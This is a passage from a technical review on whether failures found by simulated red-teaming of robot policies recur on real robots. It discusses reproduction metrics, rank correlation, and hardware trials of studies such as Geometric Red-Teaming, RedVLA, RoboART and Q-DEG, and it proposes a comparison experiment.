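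Unstable verdicts add to the problem. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 scenarios fail in every run and the other 990 fail in 5% of runs by chance. If each scenario runs once, about 60 fail, but about 50 of those will usually pass if run again. An evolutionary search that stores the first result will breed from all 60, and it can keep a scenario for many generations because of one chance failure.

On the other hand, strong optimisation may make failures more likely to transfer. Sorokin and colleagues mapped the roads on which MultiSim's surrogate predicted that the simulators would disagree, and found them between the regions of passing and failing roads. This makes sense because a small difference in braking can turn a failure at 0.95 metres into a pass when the limit is 1 metre, but it won't prevent a high-speed collision. A search that moves well past the limit should therefore find fewer borderline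 failures.

None of these studies shows which effect is stronger. Amini and colleagues used only random testing, so their results show that artefacts and unstable verdicts also occur without an optimiser. The MultiSim study compared several optimised searches but no random one. SimFusion's agreement data contain both random scenarios and scenarios from NSGA-II, but the published results don't separate them. Splitting the data by source would help, but only about ten scenarios failed in both simulators, so the split could reveal only a very large difference. A better experiment would give random and optimised searches the same budget, repeat every failure several times in two simulators, and compare failures of similar severity.

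Counting only the failures that repeat in a second simulator could change how search methods rank. Suppose one method finds 100 failures and 47% of them repeat, giving 47 confirmed failures. Another method finds 60, of which 90% repeat, giving 54. Most comparisons count failures in one simulator only, so they would rank the first method higher.

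## Whether simulated failures occur on real robots

Two simulators can share a flaw, so a failure that appears in both may never happen to a real machine. To find out, someone has to run the machine. Researchers who report that simulated failures "transfer" to hardware may mean any of three things:

- a scenario that fails in simulation also fails on the machine;
- the conditions or robot policies that do worst in simulation also do worst in reality;
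- training a robot on failures found in simulation makes the real robot more reliable.

Each of these can be true without the others. A simulator with too little friction makes every grasp harder, so it may rank objects correctly while producing many failures that don't occur on the real robot. Training on scenes that the real robot would have handled can still help, because it gives the robot more varied practice.

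### How to measure each claim

Suppose a team runs the same 200 scenarios in a simulator and on a robot. 40 fail in simulation, 30 fail on the robot, and 18 fail in both. If S is the set of simulated failures and R the set of real ones, the team can calculate two shares:

- simulated failures reproduced: |S ∩ R| / |S| = 18/40 = 45%;
- real failures foreseen: |S ∩ R| / |R| = 18/30 = 60%.

An engineer deciding whether to spend a week on a simulated failure needs to know what share of simulated failures also occur on the real robot. The share of real failures that the simulation found is more useful to a manager deciding whether the robot is ready for customers. Measuring it takes much more work because the team must also try scenarios on the real robot that passed in simulation. If the team replayed only its 40 simulated failures, it would not learn about the 12 real failures that the simulation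 missed.

The reproduced share also needs to be compared with the real robot's overall failure rate. In this example, the robot fails in 15% of all 200 scenarios, so about 15% of the simulated failures would recur even if the simulator's results were unrelated to the real ones. The reproduced share is 45%, three times that baseline.

A scenario that failed once in simulation may also pass the next time by chance. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated scenes in which a vision-language-action model does something dangerous, such as picking up a knife. With up to ten rounds of adjustment per scene, the search triggered the unsafe behaviour in 65% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. But when they repeated the adjusted scenes on the same model, a single attempt triggered it only 46% to 71% of the time. A real robot that behaved unsafely in 60% of attempts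 at these scenes would therefore agree well with the simulator. Hardware results should be compared with repeated simulations, not just with the run that first exposed the failure.

For rankings, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. With n conditions and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between condition i's rank in simulation and its rank in reality. The value is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It ignores the size of the differences, so a simulator whose success rates are always 30 percentage points too low can still score 1. The average prediction error, which is the mean absolute difference between predicted and real success rates, would reveal that problem.

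A repair is measured by how much it changes the real robot's success rate. The fairest comparison is with a robot that received the same amount of extra training on ordinary data, since extra training may help by itself.

### Printing the objects that a robot fails to handle

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, provide the most direct evidence that simulated failures recur. They searched for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail:

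1. A person or a vision-language model picks some points on the object's surface to move and others to hold in place.
2. The program moves the chosen points by random amounts and bends the rest of the surface smoothly to fit.
3. The robot attempts its task with each new shape in the simulator, from many random starting positions.
4. The shapes with the lowest success rates become the starting point for the next round.

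This is an ordinary search for the worst case. It keeps no archive of different behaviours and uses no surrogate.

Object shapes are well suited to tests on real robots because a 3D printer can use the same object model as the simulator. Goel and colleagues printed two deformed USB plugs and had an xArm 6 robot arm try to insert each one 40 times.

| Plug | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
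|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 90% |
| Deformed plug 1 | 25% | 22.5% |
| Deformed plug 2 | 45% | 55% |

Chance could explain the differences between the simulated and real rates, since a rate near 50% measured over 40 trials has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

Whether both failures count as reproduced depends on the threshold. Goel and colleagues call a failure catastrophic if success falls by more than 50%. With plug 2, success fell by 53% relative to the original plug in simulation but by only 39% on the robot, which is below the threshold, although the real drop could plausibly be anything from about 18% to 55%.

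They also tested Contact-GraspNet, which uses an object's three-dimensional shape to predict where to grip it. A Franka arm tried to grasp a printed mustard bottle and screwdriver, with 20 trials for each deformed object. It succeeded 30% of the time with the deformed bottle, compared with 80% for the original, and 35% of the time with the deformed screwdriver, compared with 90% for the original.

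All four printed shapes made the robot much less reliable, but four are too few to estimate what share of the shapes found by the search would also cause failures on hardware. If only half did, four picked at random would all cause failures about 6% of the time. The simulated grasping test alone covered 22 household objects.

The hardware trials compare deformed objects only with the originals, so they don't show how much the search contributed. In simulation, the search reduced grasping success by 76% on average, while random deformation of the same kind of points reduced it by 65%. A randomly bent bottle might therefore have been almost as hard for the real arm to grasp. The trials are good evidence that the robot is sensitive to shape, but weaker evidence that an optimiser is needed to discover this.

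Similar failure rates in simulation and on the real robot don't prove that the failures have the same cause. On the real robot, a deformed plug turned in the gripper when it touched the socket. If the simulated plug had jammed against the socket's edge, the failure rates could still have matched, but an engineer studying the simulation would have looked for the wrong defect. A better check would compare recordings of the simulated and real attempts.

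Plug insertion may also be an easier case for transfer to hardware. The controller that Goel and colleagues tested on hardware uses the positions of the plug and socket instead of camera images, so the simulator didn't have to produce realistic pictures. They warn that their simulator only approximates contact and friction, and that failures in other tasks may not transfer as well.

### Putting hazards in a robot's path

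RedVLA also includes trials on a real arm. In simulation, the method starts from a successful run and identifies where the robot's hand travels, grips objects or moves back and forth. It places a dangerous or fragile object in one of these areas, then moves the object step by step towards the hand's path until the model does something unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues ran the real trials on a Franka arm with two models, π₀ and π₀.₅. The tasks were to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl, and the arm succeeded in over 90% of ordinary attempts. They then laid a knife on the target object or stood cups along the arm's path. The arm picked up the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of attempts, with ten attempts per task.

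Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since eight unsafe results would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. More importantly, the real scenes followed the same principle as the simulated ones, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe them as copies of particular simulated scenes, so one can't calculate the share of simulated failures that recurred on the real robot. An arm that has never learned to avoid obstacles will probably hit a cup in its path whether or not anyone simulated the scene first.

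The trials show that a model can perform well on ordinary tests and still behave dangerously when there is a knife on the table. An experienced engineer might have guessed this, but it is useful to know before deployment.

### Track tests and recorded flights

Replaying failures is harder with a full-size car because the replay may end in a crash. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used simulation to choose which tests to run on a track. They specified the scenarios and safety requirements formally, generated test cases in a simulator and ran some of them with a real autonomous vehicle at an industrial testing facility. They concluded that simulation can identify useful track tests and that engineers can systematically measure the gap between simulation and reality.

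A team that takes only its most dangerous simulated scenarios to the track can measure how many are also dangerous there, but not how many real failures the simulator missed. Including some scenarios that passed in simulation lets the team estimate both.

Other researchers have looked for less expensive ways to check simulation against reality. Stocco and others compared virtual and physical tests using small-scale cars, which can run off the track without hurting anyone. Khatiri and others built simulated drone tests around real flights, so engineers can check the simulator against a recorded flight before they trust its results for harder variations. This check becomes less informative, though, as the search moves further from the recorded flight.

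### Predicting which conditions are difficult

A team may not need to know exactly which scenarios will fail. It may want to know whether a robot will cope better with blue light or with a higher table. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predict this without a physics simulator. Their method, RoboART, edits photographs from the robot's cameras:

1. Take images from the start of ordinary trials.
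2. Ask an image-editing model to make one change, such as adding a person beside the table. It produces four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
3. Feed each edited image to the robot's policy and compare the policy's internal representation with those for ordinary images.
4. Flag the image as an anomaly if the distance to the most similar ordinary images exceeds a threshold.
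5. Predict a success rate of 1 − a, where a is the share of edited images flagged.

The threshold is set from the policy's ordinary success rate. If the robot normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold flags about 35% of ordinary images. If it then flags 80 of 100 images of a higher table, the predicted success rate with that table is 20%.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the predictions on a robot arm that had to grasp objects. They compared two policies that used diffusion, which generates a movement by gradually refining random noise. Only one combined this with a conventional motion planner. They ran both policies under 12 changed conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table background, four distracting objects, a person nearby and a different table height. Each policy made at least 20 attempts per condition, for more than 500 hardware trials in total.

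The table also includes predictions from real photographs of the changed conditions, which test the method without image editing.

| Measure | Policy with planner | Policy without planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error, edited images | 10 points | 19 points |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error, real images | 20 points | 21 points |

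With a rank correlation of 0.8 over 12 conditions, a condition's predicted rank is typically about two places away from its real one, which is accurate enough to decide which conditions to examine first. RoboART also correctly predicted that changing the table's height by a few centimetres would hurt the planner-assisted policy more than having a person stand nearby, which was hard to guess in advance. The height change reduced the policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

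Noise can explain the average error for only one of the two policies, although Majumdar and colleagues describe both errors as roughly what one would expect from noise in about 20 trials. With 20 real trials and 100 edited images per condition, chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 10 points. The planner-assisted policy's error of 10 points is therefore as good as this experiment could show, but the other policy's error of 19 points is too large to be noise.

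Predictions from real photographs were no more accurate overall, so unrealistic editing can't be the main source of error. The predictions from photographs used only about 20 images per condition, which adds noise. But a robot can also succeed when an image is unusual or fail when it is familiar. The method also can't detect changes that don't show up in the camera image, such as a heavier object that looks the same.

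These trials test a predictor of difficult conditions. Each condition covers many scenarios, so a predicted success rate of 20% under blue light doesn't identify which objects the robot will drop. The results also don't show whether an automated search would find the conditions that matter most, because Majumdar and colleagues chose the 12 conditions themselves.

### A perfect ranking with the wrong failures

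SIMPLER (2024) and Polaris (2025) apply a similar idea to comparing robot policies. Both recreate real test scenes in a simulator so that developers can compare policies without running each one on a robot, and both judge the simulator by how well its results correlate with real ones. A high correlation is good evidence that a developer can use the simulator to choose between policies, but much weaker evidence that a particular simulated failure would occur on a real robot.

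Suppose three policies each attempt 100 scenes in simulation and in reality. They fail in 10, 40 and 70 scenes in simulation, and each fails equally often in reality. Simulated and real success rates are then perfectly correlated. But if the simulated and real failures occur in unrelated scenes, the better policies are expected to have few scenes where they fail in both.

| Policy | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality | Scenes that fail in both | Simulated failures reproduced |
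|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| B | 40 | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| C | 70 | 70 | 49 | 70% |

The problem is worst for policy A, the one a team is most likely to deploy. Nine out of ten of its simulated failures would not happen on the robot, and the simulator would miss nine out of ten of its real failures.

A simulator can find useful failures even if policies' success rates in simulation correlate poorly with their success rates on real robots. If all the policies succeed between 88% and 92% of the time, random variation can change their ranking even when the simulator reproduces most individual failures. Developers therefore have to compare results scene by scene to measure the share of failures the simulator reproduces.

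### Whether repairs help the real robot

The repairs in the plug experiment worked well. Goel and colleagues made a separate repaired controller for each of the two deformed plugs by training the insertion controller further in simulation with that plug and the original. They then ran the repaired controllers on the real arm without any real-world training.

| Plug | Simulation: before | Simulation: after | Robot: before | Robot: after |
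|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformed plug 1 | 25% | 87.8% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Deformed plug 2 | 45% | 93.8% | 55% | 82.5% |

Training in simulation raised real success by 67.5 points for one plug and 27.5 for the other, which also supports the claim that the simulated failures were realistic. Such gains would be unlikely if the plugs had failed for entirely different reasons in simulation and in reality.

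The repairs may slightly reduce success with the original plug. After training on deformed plug 1, it fell from 96% to 87.5% in simulation and from 90% to 85% on the robot, although Goel and colleagues report that the repairs did not reduce performance on the original. The drop on the robot is only two of 40 trials, which could easily be chance. Success with the original plug did not fall after training on the other deformed plug.

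The trials tested each repaired controller only on the original plug and the deformed plug it had trained with. They therefore show that a team can repair a failure it has found, but not that the repaired robot can handle a new shape. This limitation matters more if the search found only a few of the shapes that cause failures.

Majumdar and colleagues took the three conditions in which the planner-assisted policy was predicted to perform worst (blue light, a different table height and a blue table) and recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each, which took about an hour per condition. Training on the old and new data together made the robot two to seven times as successful in those conditions. It also became two to five times as successful under other colours of light and background, for which it had no new data.

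Majumdar and colleagues collected the training data on the real robot and used the prediction only to choose which conditions to record. They compared the resulting policy with the original, so the gain combines the effects of choosing difficult conditions and adding 300 demonstrations. The policy also improved in conditions they hadn't recorded, which suggests that some of the gain came from more varied data in general. Recording the same number of demonstrations in three randomly chosen conditions would show how much the prediction added.

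### Q-DEG's real-robot trials

Zhao and colleagues ran the comparison most relevant to choosing a search method. They trained the vision-language-action model π₀.₅ on 40 simulated demonstrations for each of two tasks: reaching for a bowl in the centre of a table, and reaching for a bowl next to a plate. They then looked for difficult scenes using Q-DEG's quality-diversity search, plain CMA-ES and random variation, with 832 simulated attempts for each method. They trained a copy of the model on the successful attempts from each method's scenes, and trained the base model for the same number of extra steps on the original demonstrations.

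A Kinova JACO arm then attempted each task 20 times with each of the four models, for 160 trials. A trial counted as a success if the arm moved its gripper around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes. Zhao and colleagues alternated between models during testing so that a change such as different lighting in the room would not affect only one model.

The model trained on Q-DEG's scenes did best. Each of the others often moved the gripper to one particular wrong place. In the task with the plate, the base model tended to go to an empty area above and to the right of the bowl, and the model trained on CMA-ES scenes often stopped below and to the right. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that these models had memorised positions from their training data. Q-DEG's more varied scenes made the model rely more on the bowl's actual position.

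Equal training makes this a fairer test of the repair than comparing a robot before and after the repair. But with only 20 trials each, 10 successes against 16 would not be a statistically significant difference, while 10 against 17 just would be.

The trials also don't establish that Q-DEG's failures recur in reality. The base model had learned these two tasks only from simulated demonstrations, so its training on them included no real camera images. Training on scenes with different lighting, colours and camera positions may have prepared it for real images. That would be a practical benefit of searching for variety, even if the base model would have succeeded on the real arm in many of the scenes where it failed in simulation. To find out whether the failures recur, someone would have to build some of Q-DEG's failing scenes on a real table and test the base model in them.

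### Whether transfer depends on the search method

None of the robot-arm experiments compares how often failures found by diversity-driven and surrogate-guided searches recur on the same physical robot. Goel and colleagues searched for the worst case, Majumdar and colleagues used a predictor without a search, and Zhao and colleagues compared repairs. There are reasons to expect either method's failures to recur more often than the other's.

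A surrogate learns from simulated runs, so it also learns the simulator's flaws. A regular flaw may be easier to predict than a rare mistake by the robot, so the surrogate may steer the search towards the flaw.

A search for variety may find more kinds of simulator artefact as well as more kinds of real failure. It is designed to fill every part of its feature map, including unusual combinations of camera position, lighting and object placement, which the simulator's developers are least likely to have checked against reality.

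The methods could also have the same average reproduced share over many projects but differ in how much it varies between projects. Suppose a simulator produces ten equally common groups of failures, of which seven also occur on the robot and three are artefacts. A diversity-driven search that finds five failures in each group has a reproduced share of 35/50 = 70%. A surrogate-guided search might instead find 46 failures in one group and four elsewhere. Its reproduced share would be at least 92% if the large group also occurs on the robot, and at most 8% if that group is an artefact. A team that runs the surrogate-guided search only once could therefore get almost entirely false alarms.

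False alarms are also easier to discover when a search finds many similar failures. If 46 failures look alike, replaying two or three of them on the robot will usually show whether the whole group is realistic. Checking a varied set takes at least one replay for each group of similar failures.

### An experiment that could answer the question

A direct comparison would use one robot and give each method the same simulation budget. A robot arm that picks up objects would be a good choice, because a person can reproduce many of the scenario's parameters with a ruler and a lamp, and a failed attempt usually does little damage. The experiment could proceed as follows:

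1. Choose parameters that people can set accurately on a real table, such as the positions of the objects, the camera and the light.
2. Run random sampling, a quality-diversity search, a surrogate-guided search and a combined method with the same number of simulator runs. Count the runs used to train a surrogate.
3. Repeat every failure several times in the simulator, and record its failure rate.
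4. Draw a random sample of the remaining failures from each method. Choosing the most severe or most interesting ones would bias the result.
5. Build each scene and let the robot attempt it five times. Mix the methods' scenes in random order, and don't tell the person who judges success which method produced which scene.
6. Count a failure as reproduced if the robot fails in at least three of the five attempts. Group the real failures by the arm's recorded movements, using the same rule for every method.

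The comparison needs a fairly large sample. If 50% of one method's failures recur and 70% of another's do, the team needs about 93 scenes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five attempts per scene, this comes to 930 attempts for two methods and 1,860 for all four. If each attempt takes three minutes, comparing all four takes 93 hours of robot time, plus the time to set up 372 scenes. The 1,860 attempts are more than three times as many as Majumdar and colleagues ran, but a laboratory with a few arms could easily run them.

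These numbers assume that the sampled failures are independent. Failures from a single search often resemble one another, so 93 scenes from one run may provide little more information than a handful. The team should run each search perhaps ten times and sample about nine or ten failures from each run. That would also show how much the share of failures that reproduce varies between runs, which matters to a company that will run the search only once.

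To measure what share of real failures the methods predicted, the team would need another sample of scenes, drawn at random regardless of the simulation results. If the robot failed in 10% of them, 300 scenes would provide about 30 real failures. For each one, the team would check whether any method had found a simulated failure in the same group. This sample would also reveal failures that all four methods had missed, including those the simulator cannot produce.
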